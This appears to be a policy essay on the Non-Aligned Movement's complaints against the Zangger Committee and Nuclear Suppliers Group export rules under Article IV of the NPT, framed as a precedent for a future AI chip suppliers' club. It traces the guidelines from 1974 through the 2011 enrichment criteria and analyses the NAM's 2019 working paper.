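# Non-Aligned Objections to Nuclear Supplier Clubs, and What They Predict for an AI Club

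## The treaty, the supplier clubs and the Non-Aligned Movement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It divides its members into two classes. Five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now. All the other members, the non-nuclear-weapon states, renounce nuclear weapons and let inspectors check that they comply. In return, they are promised that the five will negotiate towards disarmament and that every member will have access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

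Much of that technology comes from a few dozen countries, whose governments coordinate the terms of sale in two informal groups, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM), a grouping of mostly developing states, has objected to those terms for decades. Its objection, the Article IV complaint, is named after the treaty article that gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology without discrimination and obliges members who have the technology to help the others get it. The NAM argues that the suppliers take back part of what the treaty gave by adding conditions it does not contain, in groups to which most buyers do not belong.

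People who design international AI agreements have reason to study this dispute. Advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, also come from few countries. The nuclear bargain, in which countries accept limits and inspection in return for a share of the benefits, is an obvious model for an AI treaty. If a group of chip suppliers then set its own terms of sale alongside such a treaty, it would be in roughly the same position as the nuclear suppliers have been since the 1970s.

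### Who owes what to whom

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), separates nuclear-weapon states from non-nuclear-weapon states by date. Article IX.3 reserves nuclear-weapon status for countries that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A country that first tests one later is still a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, even if it has nuclear weapons.

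Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from handing nuclear weapons to anyone or helping a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them. Article II bars the other members from making, receiving or otherwise acquiring them. Article III.1 requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In Article VI, all members undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for it and assigns no one to verify it. This imbalance helps explain much of the anger in the disputes that follow, because access to technology is the only benefit that a non-nuclear-weapon state can hope to receive routinely in return for its commitments.

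The dispute over suppliers centres on four paragraphs of the treaty. Under Article III.2, each member "undertakes not to provide" two kinds of goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply. The first is "source or special fissionable material". Source material includes natural uranium and thorium, and special fissionable material includes plutonium and enriched uranium. The second is equipment or non-nuclear material "especially designed or prepared" for making, processing or using special fissionable material. A member may not, for example, sell a reactor or its fuel to a country without recognised nuclear weapons unless inspectors can follow the material. Buyers inside the treaty have already accepted inspection under Article III.1, so Article III.2 matters mainly for sales to countries outside it. The Zangger Committee (2026) explained this in its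 paper for this year's Review Conference, where members review the treaty, normally every five years.

Article III.3 protects inspected states by requiring safeguards to operate "in a manner designed to comply with Article IV" and "to avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". This duty falls on the IAEA and on the governments that negotiate safeguards with it. It is less clear whether the duty also applies to an exporter that attaches its own conditions, since the paragraph concerns "the safeguards required by this Article" and does not mention export conditions.

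Article IV.1 bars any interpretation of the treaty that would affect the "inalienable right" of all members to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". It does not, on its own, require anyone to supply anything.

Article IV.2 goes further. All members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and each has a right to take part in it. Members "in a position to do so" must also cooperate in developing those uses further, with special regard to non-nuclear-weapon states and poorer regions. This is a real duty, which in practice falls on whoever has something to sell or teach, but the article sets no quantity, price or date. The drafters were more specific in Article V, which covers peaceful nuclear explosions, a 1960s idea for projects such as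 digging canals. It says the charge for the explosive devices must be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs.

Most of the dispute is over three phrases in Article IV. One of them, "without discrimination," could mean that a seller must apply the same rules to every member, or that every member must end up with comparable access. A rule can meet one of these standards and fail the other.

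The phrase "in conformity with Articles I and II" ties the right to the ban on weapons. It doesn't specify whether the IAEA judges a buyer's conformity after inspection or each exporter judges it before selling. In a statement at the 2005 Review Conference, published by New Paradigms Forum as *NPT Article IV*, the United States treated any right to receive benefits as conditional on the buyer meeting the treaty's non-proliferation obligations. It added that Article I separately obliges the nuclear-weapon states not to assist a weapons programme.

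How much suppliers owe under "fullest possible exchange" depends on the meaning of "possible". They owe a great deal if only engineering and money limit what is possible, but much less if a supplier's doubts about the buyer also count as a limit.

### Why the same equipment makes electricity and bombs

This matters largely because much civilian nuclear equipment is also useful for making weapons, starting with the equipment that produces fuel. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors need a few per cent and a weapon needs about ninety, but the machines work on the same principle, so an operator who can enrich uranium for reactors is well on the way to being able to enrich it for weapons.

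The other route uses plutonium, which a uranium-fuelled reactor makes from some of its uranium as it runs. A reprocessing plant chemically treats the used fuel to separate out the plutonium, which can then be used in fresh fuel or a bomb. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, explains in its profile *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that suppliers class enrichment and reprocessing as particularly sensitive because they can lead directly to weapons-usable material.

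In 1974, India showed that nuclear exports could be used to make a nuclear device. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, traces the plutonium in India's first device to a Canadian reactor that used heavy water from the United States. (Heavy water slows neutrons down, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium.) India had never joined the NPT, so it did not violate that treaty, but the exporters had meant their goods for peaceful use.

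Goods less directly tied to the reactor are also less obviously nuclear. A dual-use item is a good or technology with both civilian and weapons uses. Reitmann gives the examples of certain valves, pumps and lasers. High-precision machine tools are another example, since a tool that cuts aircraft parts to fine tolerances can also cut centrifuge parts. Iraq was an NPT member, but according to NTI, much of its secret weapons programme consisted of buying dual-use goods that the suppliers' rules did not then cover and using them to make at home what it could not openly import.

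Peaceful uses of nuclear technology include more than generating electricity. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025), a paper by researchers associated with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists medical diagnosis, radiation therapy, breeding new crop varieties, controlling insects and tracing pollutants in water. A state with no plans for a power reactor can therefore have a practical interest in Article IV.

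### What inspectors get to see

Before the NPT, an IAEA safeguards agreement typically covered particular items, such as a reactor or a shipment of fuel. Since 1971, the standard form has been the comprehensive, or "full-scope", safeguards agreement, which covers all source and special fissionable material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. The government declares what material it has and where, and inspectors verify that none of it has gone missing.

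Inspections under a comprehensive agreement can miss a plant that the government has not declared. After the discovery of clandestine programmes in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA's board approved a model for a second agreement in 1997, the additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more places. Maletta and her colleagues point out that without a protocol, the IAEA cannot confirm that all of a country's nuclear material, declared or not, is in peaceful use. They count 182 states with a comprehensive agreement in place at the end of 2024. Of these, 142 also had an additional protocol, and the other 40 had only the comprehensive agreement. A further 13 had signed a protocol but not ratified it.

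An additional protocol is voluntary, and a state can decline one without breaking the NPT. This matters to the dispute because the NSG has made the protocol, or an approved regional arrangement in its place, a condition of supply for enrichment and reprocessing equipment. A buyer's government must accept one or the other before an exporter will sell it that equipment.

### The two clubs

A supplier club is an informal group of exporting governments that agree on common export rules without a treaty. The older of the two nuclear clubs was formed because Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for handling special fissionable material, but the treaty does not define that phrase. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen current and prospective supplier states met in Vienna to agree on a definition and on export conditions that would keep commercial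 competition fair. The Swiss professor Claude Zangger chaired the meetings.

The Zangger Committee produced the trigger list, which names nuclear goods whose export "triggers" a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The list ranges from uranium and plutonium to reactors and the plants that enrich, fabricate or reprocess fuel, and its annex grows more detailed as the technology develops. The committee now has 39 members, all NPT parties able to supply something on the list.

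The NSG first met in London in 1975, in response to India's test. It included suppliers that had not joined the NPT, such as France, and its rules go beyond Article III.2. The group has 48 participating governments, according to a slide presentation for this year's Review Conference (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Part 1 of its guidelines sets conditions for supplying the goods and technology on a trigger list. Part 2 covers dual-use items, for which governments weigh the risk of misuse case by case. Speaking for the group's chair at the same conference, Tropepi (2026) said in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that Article III.2 covers neither technology, such as reactor design information, nor dual-use equipment, and that this is why the NSG is useful. A critic can read the same statement as an admission that the suppliers regulate things the treaty does not cover.

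Both clubs decide by consensus, so any one government can block a change, and neither club's rules are legally binding. The NSG has no treaty, formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles its paperwork. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which contains the NSG's official self-description, the group stresses that each government applies the guidelines through its own law and decides on its own export licences, so the club itself never approves or refuses a sale.

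When a government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the other participants. According to the group's published FAQ, none of them approves such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused, so one refusal can affect the buyer's chances with other suppliers. The guidelines also have influence well beyond the group's membership. Maletta and colleagues name six outside states that have told the IAEA they will follow them unilaterally (India, Israel, Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates), and cite a 2015 report by the group's chair that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists. This is considerable reach for a voluntary arrangement among 48 governments, and it helps explain why states outside the group care about what happens in it.

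### The Non-Aligned Movement

The NAM dates from 1961, when governments that did not want to side formally with Washington or Moscow held their first summit in Belgrade, largely on the initiative of the Yugoslav president, Josip Broz Tito. Like the supplier clubs, it is loosely organized. It has no formal constitution or permanent secretariat, and its chair changes from summit to summit.

At NPT meetings, the movement acts through joint working papers and joint statements, which one delegation reads out for the group. NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* records ten such working papers for the 2019 session of the committee that prepares the Review Conferences. The group submits them as the Non-Aligned states parties to the treaty, which excludes India and Pakistan because they belong to the movement but not to the NPT. The group's declared first priority is nuclear disarmament. It regularly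 raises its complaint about suppliers in its papers on peaceful uses, and it submitted papers on the "inalienable right" in 2013, 2021 and 2024, among other years.

These papers are good evidence of the movement's common position but weaker evidence of what any one member wants. The NAM decides by consensus, which, according to NTI, requires substantial agreement but not unanimity. A government that has no nuclear programme and has never been refused a licence can go along with the text without losing much.

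Some nuclear suppliers also take part in the NAM. Argentina and South Africa belong to both supplier clubs and Brazil belongs to the NSG, and all three are NAM members or observers. These three countries held the NSG chair between the 2022 and 2026 Review Conferences, Argentina twice. Maletta and colleagues find that states in both groups have often sympathized with the NAM's complaint, and that Argentina and Brazil, while in the chair, spoke of the need to balance non-proliferation against the effect on other states' technological and industrial development.

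## What the suppliers require beyond the treaty

In the early 1970s, the suppliers' rules were mainly an attempt to define one phrase in Article III.2 of the NPT. By 2011 they included a list of conditions for buying an enrichment plant, several of which do not appear in the treaty. There were long gaps between changes, and the suppliers' disagreements with one another shaped the rules about as much as their worries about buyers did.

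### Defining "especially designed or prepared"

The fifteen states that began meeting in Vienna in 1971 had the fairly narrow job of agreeing on which equipment exports needed safeguards. Without a shared list, an exporter that required safeguards on a particular pump could lose the contract to a competitor that didn't.

The Zangger Committee dealt with this in two memoranda. One listed nuclear materials, and the other listed non-nuclear materials for reactors and equipment such as reactors and enrichment plants. According to a history of the committee in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members exchanged notes promising to apply the memoranda through their own export laws. Most then wrote identical letters to the IAEA, which published the package in September 1974. The members also agreed to tell each other confidentially every April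 what they had sold or licensed to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

The committee set three conditions for supplying non-nuclear-weapon states that have not joined the NPT. The buyer must not divert nuclear material to explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on what it receives, and must not re-export the goods to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards on them too. The committee's rules matter to a buyer inside the treaty mostly if it wants to resell something, in which case it should use the trigger list to decide on its own exports.

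Under these conditions, safeguards applied only to the goods supplied and the material they processed or produced, so a country outside the treaty could buy an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one alongside it.

The trigger list has grown a good deal since then. The committee added heavy water plants in 1978 and more detail on centrifuges in 1984, and in 1994 it made its largest expansion of the enrichment section. It sometimes narrows the list, as in November 2025, when it clarified that the controls on heavy water apply only to water for use in a reactor. A buyer could object that exporters alone decide what the treaty's phrase covers, but could less easily argue that the committee has invented a new kind of obligation, since its conditions stay close to what Article III.2 already requires.

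### The London meetings

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed the limits of this approach. The Canadian reactor that made the plutonium had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to supply it before the IAEA existed. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British government files to reconstruct what the suppliers did next.

The idea of a new group came out of a discussion on 31 July 1974 between Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and his planning staff. The United States could have tried to extend the Zangger Committee's work, but France had not joined the NPT and would not accept rules tied to it. Charles Van Doren, an American official, told the British that it might have been wiser not to link the committee's conclusions to the treaty so explicitly. The United States therefore invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany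 to separate talks. These began in London in 1975, and the participants tried to keep them secret.

The American invitation already went beyond Article III.2 by proposing physical protection for nuclear material and special restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. It also suggested stricter terms for countries or regions where sensitive exports might add to the risk of conflict. A supplier could therefore treat two buyers differently because of where they were, even if both had accepted the same inspections.

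The suppliers argued hardest over comprehensive safeguards. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted to make them a condition of supply, so that a country buying even one item on the trigger list would have to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. NPT members already had to accept such inspections, so the condition would mainly have affected countries like India and Pakistan, which would have had to accept the treaty's inspection system without joining the treaty.

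France refused to link exports to NPT membership. It considered the link discriminatory and was outside the treaty itself. It also refused to create a formal institution. French officials said they wanted to avoid anything resembling CoCom, the Cold War committee in which the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc and each member could veto the others' sales. France would agree only to harmonize the rules enough that no supplier could win business by asking for weaker guarantees.

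France was fairly isolated in opposing comprehensive safeguards. Before the September 1975 meeting, the British believed that four of the seven suppliers supported them and that two more would go along if France did. Britain had also explored an alternative it called "contamination", in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. Officials hoped the French would dislike this nearly as much and would settle for a compromise that required comprehensive safeguards only for buyers of sensitive equipment and technology. But in late November 1975 France approved a version of the guidelines that did not require comprehensive safeguards at all.

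In return, France wanted confirmation that the guidelines would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT. The Zangger Committee's conditions applied to buyers outside the treaty, while the new guidelines covered sales to any non-nuclear-weapon state. A treaty member that had already accepted comprehensive inspection would have to give suppliers the same promises as a country that had accepted almost no inspection. France asked for this in the name of non-discrimination, but it gave treaty members a reason to complain about the group.

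The guidelines did not apply to exports to nuclear-weapon states. Stewart reports that one of Britain's aims in 1975 was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and he thinks the other nuclear powers probably had similar aims.

### Customers and the fear of looking like a cartel

The suppliers also had to decide who could join. In November 1975 they agreed to invite a second set of countries, including Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and East Germany. They considered Australia but left it out, because inviting it as a seller of uranium would have made it hard to refuse South Africa, Niger and Gabon. Before they had published any rules, they also discussed admitting developing "customer" countries, which they expected could include India and Pakistan, but Stewart found that they made no decision.

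Secrecy was meanwhile becoming a problem. Newspapers had learned about the talks, and in October 1975 the *Financial Times* described their progress. The article dismayed British officials, who worried about keeping France involved. Several participants were anxious not to look like a cartel. Publication also had a practical purpose, because companies needed to see the export rules to follow them.

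The group agreed at its September 1977 meeting to publish its guidelines. On 11 January 1978, fifteen governments sent them to the IAEA. Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, shows that a minister placed copies in the House of Commons library the next day. The agency circulated the guidelines in February as INFCIRC/254, and the current, much revised version still carries that number.

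The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978) contains sixteen paragraphs. Some of them restate ideas from the Zangger Committee, but many ask for more than Article III.2 does:

- The buyer's government must formally promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive device.
- It must agree with the supplier on how to protect the material and facilities against theft and unauthorized use.
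- It must obtain the supplier's consent before reselling the most sensitive goods, and before enriching uranium above 20 per cent in a plant that uses the supplier's technology.
- If it buys enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water technology, it must accept safeguards on other plants of the same type that it builds.

The last requirement was meant to stop a country from buying one inspected plant and copying it. For at least twenty years, the suppliers would presume conclusively that any new plant of the same type used the technology they had sold, so the buyer could not escape safeguards by showing that its own engineers had designed the second plant. Article III.2 covers materials and equipment, so this requirement extended safeguards considerably, from goods to knowledge.

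The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in supplying enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not define restraint. They also asked suppliers to encourage buyers to share ownership or operation of these plants with the supplier or other countries.

The governments' covering letters show how much they still disagreed. Italy wrote that the guidelines could not limit its rights under Article IV, so at least one supplier saw from the beginning that they might conflict with the treaty. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany all argued for comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply, an issue on which the Soviet Union was closer to the United States than France was.

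### Fourteen years without a meeting

The full group did not meet again until March 1991. Jimmy Carter, who became American president in 1977, cared most about stopping the spread of reprocessing, and that year his administration proposed an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that the study had sidelined the dispute over comprehensive safeguards.

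France also opposed further meetings. Its stated reason was that another meeting would revive the feeling among developing countries outside the group that the suppliers were ganging up on them. This is early evidence that the complaint affected what the suppliers did, although France had other reasons for wanting the group to stay quiet. For example, a new meeting would have reopened the question of comprehensive safeguards, on which France was outnumbered.

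While the group was inactive, Pakistan showed how a country could get around the guidelines by buying ordinary industrial goods and using them to build an enrichment plant, instead of buying a whole plant. These goods included inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Inverters are common in industry, but some high-frequency models can also drive gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. By 1976, British officials suspected that Pakistan wanted inverters for this purpose, but no trigger list included them.

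Britain decided to control its own exports and then approached other manufacturing countries one at a time, which was clearly cumbersome. Stewart argues that the lack of a functioning group made controls on such goods slow and patchy. His documents suggest that regular meetings might not have solved the problem, because Britain was wary of discussing Pakistan with the Soviet Union, which belonged to the group, and France preferred informal contacts.

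In 1981, Britain took a proposal to control centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee instead. One reason it gave was that the committee drew its authority from the NPT, so the G77, the main coalition of developing countries at the United Nations, could less easily attack it as a discriminatory club of nuclear haves. But the committee could only list goods especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so it couldn't do much about inverters.

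### The changes of 1992

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors uncovered Iraq's clandestine nuclear programme and its purchases of dual-use goods. The discovery gave governments the political support to act, although Carlton Thorne, who chaired the NSG's working group on dual-use goods, later insisted that governments had known about the problem well before. A committee of NPT members at the 1990 Review Conference had already recommended comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply and better coordination on goods outside Article III.2, though the conference adopted no final document.

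The group met in The Hague in March 1991 and agreed on its main reforms in Warsaw in April 1992. By then France had decided to join the NPT and had dropped its objection to comprehensive safeguards, which ended the old dispute. Many other suppliers already required these safeguards under national policy.

The new rule applied to all significant new exports of trigger-list goods to non-nuclear-weapon states. Suppliers could still honour contracts from before 3 April 1992 and make exceptions for items essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Once France had joined the treaty, every member of the group belonged to it, so the rule did not disrupt trade among them. It mainly affected India, Pakistan and Israel, which were outside the treaty. The group exempted India in 2008.

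For developing countries inside the NPT, this change was arguably a benefit. They already had to accept comprehensive safeguards, and until 1992 some suppliers had been willing to sell to countries that had not accepted them. The group later wrote, in an account of itself in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, that only treaty members and others with comprehensive safeguards could now benefit from nuclear transfers.

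The dual-use guidelines are harder to connect to the treaty. They became Part 2 of INFCIRC/254, and the original guidelines became Part 1. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* are meant to control goods that could make a "major contribution" to a nuclear explosive or to unsafeguarded nuclear fuel work. A country might want the same goods to make aircraft or medical equipment, so the controls also affect industries unrelated to nuclear energy, to which Article IV's promise of access does not apply.

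The members also began to send each other denial notices when they refused dual-use exports. This prevents a buyer from trying one exporter after another. Because the notices are confidential, the buyer may not know why a second supplier is hesitating.

The group's official history dates the dual-use guidelines to 1992, and Argentina, speaking as the group's chair in 2022, marked their thirtieth anniversary. A footnote in the first revised version of Part 1 that the IAEA circulated already refers to Part 2, which contains the dual-use guidelines. In *Joyner on the NSG*, a blog post, the law professor Joyner (2011) dates them to 2002, which is ten years too late, but his argument does not depend on the date.

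The members kept adding rules after Warsaw. In 1994 they adopted the "non-proliferation principle," under which a government should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the goods will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. This applies even if the buyer belongs to the NPT and has met all the other conditions because, the group explains, treaty membership does not always guarantee compliance. This may be the group's most far-reaching rule, since it leaves the exporter to judge whether the buyer can be trusted, which Article IV leaves open.

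In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" rule, which lets governments block exports of unlisted goods if the buyer may intend them for a weapons programme. In 2005 it made effective export controls in the buyer's country a criterion for nuclear supply.

### The enrichment and reprocessing criteria of 2011

Throughout these changes, the rule on enrichment and reprocessing stayed almost the same. The guidelines that the IAEA (2003) circulated still called only for restraint by suppliers, as the 1978 version had. A supplier could refuse a sale without giving a reason, or approve one without breaking any specific criterion.

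In 2011 the members finally agreed on a list. Under the text in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011), a supplier should not authorize a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer meets at least the following conditions:

- It belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA report or board decision about a serious failure to comply with safeguards.
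- It adheres to the NSG's own guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has made an agreement with the supplier that rules out explosive use, guarantees safeguards permanently and covers resale.
- It has committed itself to agreed standards of physical protection and nuclear safety.

The buyer should also have comprehensive safeguards and an additional protocol in force. Until the protocol is in force, a supplier may instead accept a country that applies other suitable safeguards agreements with the IAEA, including a regional system of accounting for nuclear material that the IAEA's board has approved. This alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, both NSG members, which run a joint agency to check each other's nuclear material and had no additional protocol in 2011. A country without such a partner would need the protocol.

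The criterion on the NSG's guidelines is remarkable for a voluntary group. It requires a country to agree to follow the guidelines before it can buy this technology, even if the country had no part in writing them and objects to them at every Review Conference. The guidelines' legal status does not change, but a country that wants the technology has little choice about following them.

Even a buyer that meets every criterion will probably not receive the full technology. For established enrichment technologies, suppliers should avoid transferring designs and manufacturing methods and should seek terms that prevent the buyer from copying the plant, an arrangement engineers often call a "black box". The supplier should also seek a legally binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 per cent. The 1978 rule allowed higher enrichment with the supplier's consent. Partners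 in a joint enrichment company may still share the technology among themselves.

The 2011 text does acknowledge the treaty. It describes all states that meet the criteria as "eligible" for enrichment transfers and requires suppliers to apply the special arrangements consistently with Article IV. The current guidelines also have a paragraph on access for peaceful uses, which a slide presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group lists among the group's "supporting activities", separately from the main rules on transfers.

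In a post on Jeffrey Lewis's blog, *Arms Control Wonk*, Joyner argued that the gap between the NSG's guidelines and the principles of the NPT had never been wider. This seems right as a description of the rules on enrichment and reprocessing. But he exaggerated one point when he wrote that a buyer must be free of any suspicion whatsoever, because the criterion covers only serious breaches and specified IAEA findings or decisions. Lewis strongly disagreed with the post's conclusion and wondered whether the United States had obtained enough restrictions. Whether the treaty permits such conditions is a separate legal question.

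The following table compares the main requirements as they stood after 2011.

| | NPT | Zangger Committee | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buyers** | All non-nuclear-weapon states | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty | All non-nuclear-weapon states |
| **Goods** | Nuclear material, and equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for it | The same, itemized in a trigger list | A similar trigger list, plus related technology, dual-use goods and some unlisted goods |
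| **Inspection** | Comprehensive safeguards for members; safeguards on supplied nuclear material for others | Safeguards on what the supplier provides and the material it produces | Comprehensive safeguards for trigger-list goods |
| **Additional protocol** | Not required | Not required | Required for enrichment and reprocessing, with a regional alternative |
| **Promises to the supplier** | None specified | No diversion to explosives, and controls on re-export | No explosive use, physical protection, controls on resale and fallback safeguards |
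| **Dual-use goods** | No specific rule | Outside its mandate | Case-by-case licensing, with exchange of denial notices |
| **Supplier's judgement** | No explicit test | No explicit test | Supplier must be satisfied that the sale will not aid proliferation, and may add conditions |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### Three requests from the same buyer

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state has been an NPT member for decades. It has comprehensive safeguards in force and no dispute with the IAEA, but it has never signed an additional protocol and does not take part in a regional system. It belongs to neither supplier club. It asks foreign governments to approve three purchases: fuel for a power reactor, a high-precision machine tool and a uranium enrichment plant.

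The treaty allows the sale of reactor fuel because the buyer's comprehensive safeguards will cover it. Article IV.2 also obliges members to facilitate such exchanges, though it doesn't require any particular country to sell. The fuel is on the Zangger Committee's trigger list, but the committee's conditions apply to buyers outside the treaty, so they don't block this sale.

The NSG's rules require the buyer's government to promise that it will not use the fuel for an explosive device, agree on physical protection and accept controls on resale. It must also promise to accept safeguards on the supplied goods if its comprehensive agreement ever ends. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out another way to verify how the fuel is used, and if the buyer rejects it, the supplier can ask for the fuel back. The supplier may also want a say in any later reprocessing,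 since used fuel contains plutonium. None of these conditions requires an additional protocol. The sale can probably go ahead unless the supplier has doubts about the buyer or is bound by stricter national law.

Suppose the buyer wants the machine tool for an aircraft factory. Neither Article III.2 nor the Zangger Committee's rules cover the tool, because it was not designed especially for nuclear use. Article IV gives the buyer little help, since making aircraft is not a peaceful use of nuclear energy. If the tool were for a reactor workshop, the buyer could at least argue that the sale was part of the "fullest possible exchange".

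Under the NSG's dual-use rules, the exporting government first checks whether a tool meets the technical specifications on the list. If it does, the government weighs the risk that someone will use the tool in a weapons programme or in uninspected nuclear work, then decides whether to grant a licence. The lack of an additional protocol doesn't rule out the sale, though a cautious official might count it against the buyer. If the government refuses, its denial notice will make it harder for the buyer to get the same tool from other members.

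Refusals can also make a country's later purchases harder. The 2011 guidelines ask suppliers to be especially restrained about sensitive nuclear exports when more than one member has an active denial notice against companies or institutions in the buyer's country. If two members each refused to sell a machine tool to companies in a country, that country could therefore have more trouble buying an enrichment plant later.

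The treaty does not specifically ban enrichment. The enrichment plant would be under comprehensive safeguards, which satisfies Article III.2, and Article IV makes no exception for sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. The Zangger Committee lists enrichment equipment, but its conditions would not prevent supply to a treaty member with safeguards.

Under the NSG's rules, a buyer without an additional protocol or an approved regional arrangement fails the 2011 test, and every participating government should refuse to sell it the plant. Before 2011 the guidelines called only for restraint, so a willing supplier could have approved the sale to the same buyer.

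The buyer could sign and ratify a protocol. It would then need to adhere to the NSG's guidelines, report on its export controls to the Security Council and negotiate an agreement with the supplier. Having met these conditions, it would be eligible for a plant that it could operate but not copy, if a government was willing to sell it one.

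## What the Non-Aligned states object to

A government that wants an enrichment plant under these rules could object that the treaty never mentions an additional protocol, that it had no part in writing the criteria, that some other country got easier terms, or that nobody had offered it much help. The Non-Aligned states make all four objections, sometimes in the same paragraph, on behalf of members who want different things.

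The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties set out the movement's position at length in a March 2019 working paper, *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy*. Only about a quarter of its 25 paragraphs deal directly with the terms of nuclear exports. The rest cover matters such as the IAEA's aid programme, reactor safety, radioactive waste, attacks on nuclear plants and leaks of confidential inspection data. Later papers under the same title keep much of the text.

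### The claims in the 2019 paper

The group makes its central claim in paragraph 12, where it expresses "deep concern" about continuing limits on exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology to developing countries, and calls them "inconsistent with the provisions of the Treaty". This seems to say that every limit breaks the treaty, but two sentences later the group asks only for the immediate removal of restrictions "that are incompatible with the provisions of the Treaty". That implies some restrictions are compatible and could stay, but the group doesn't say which. The vagueness makes the text easier for many governments to sign, but it also lets any supplier reply that its own conditions are compatible.

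Paragraph 13 concerns the word "sensitivity", which suppliers apply mainly to enrichment and reprocessing. The group argues that the treaty does not prohibit the transfer or use of any peaceful technology on the grounds that it is sensitive, and requires only that the technology be under full IAEA safeguards. The text supports this fairly well, since Article IV makes no exception for sensitive technology. But Article IV doesn't mention enrichment either. At this year's Review Conference, a British delegate said that the treaty gives no standalone right to enrichment, according to the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), an automatic transcript of a session on peaceful uses.

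In paragraph 14 the group says that states should deal with proliferation through agreements that all of them negotiate, and that control arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States". Neither supplier club meets this standard, since existing members decide whom to admit and the NSG keeps its denial notices confidential. Taken literally, the demand probably goes further than the group intends, because "all States" includes India, Pakistan and Israel, which have not joined the treaty. They would help write the rules for nuclear trade, even though under the same paragraph they would get no nuclear supplies until they join.

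Paragraphs 8 and 9 are about the fuel cycle, the series of steps from mining uranium to storing or reprocessing used fuel. The group says each member has a sovereign right to choose its own policy. It applies this to proposals for guaranteed fuel supplies and other multilateral arrangements, which could spare a country the need to enrich uranium itself. The group doesn't reject such proposals, but it wants all IAEA members to decide on them by consensus, and it wants each country to remain free to develop "a full national fuel cycle". In effect, it wants every IAEA member to have a veto over fuel arrangements, like the one suppliers have over the rules of their clubs.

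Paragraphs 6 and 7 and part of paragraph 12 concern the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps developing countries use nuclear technology in fields such as medicine, farming and water management. The group opposes any new criteria for selecting projects and any attempt to use the programme for political purposes. It also says the aid must not carry "political, economic, military or other conditions" incompatible with the IAEA's statute. These demands are directed at the agency and its donors. The supplier clubs don't run the programme, though many of their member governments fund it.

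Finally, in paragraph 23, the group objects to "unilateral, politically motivated attempts" to stop members from using their rights, and says that no one should use interpretations of safeguards for this purpose. It quotes Article III.3, under which safeguards must not hamper economic development. The worry has a practical basis, because under the NSG's 2011 criteria a country could lose access to enrichment technology over a dispute about what inspectors' findings mean. In paragraph 19, the group similarly says that nuclear safety and security must not become a "pretext or leverage" for denying technology to developing countries.

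### The controls that the movement wants

In the same working paper, the group also demands stricter controls. Paragraph 20 says that any new supply of nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state should require full-scope safeguards and a legally binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The safeguards requirement is essentially the NSG's 1992 rule, which goes beyond Article III.2.

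This makes it hard for the group to argue that a condition is illegitimate just because the treaty doesn't contain it. The group could reply that treaty members discussed comprehensive safeguards at the 1990 Review Conference, before the suppliers adopted the rule, but never had the same chance to discuss the 2011 criteria. That distinction is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from what the treaty allows to how states make rules.

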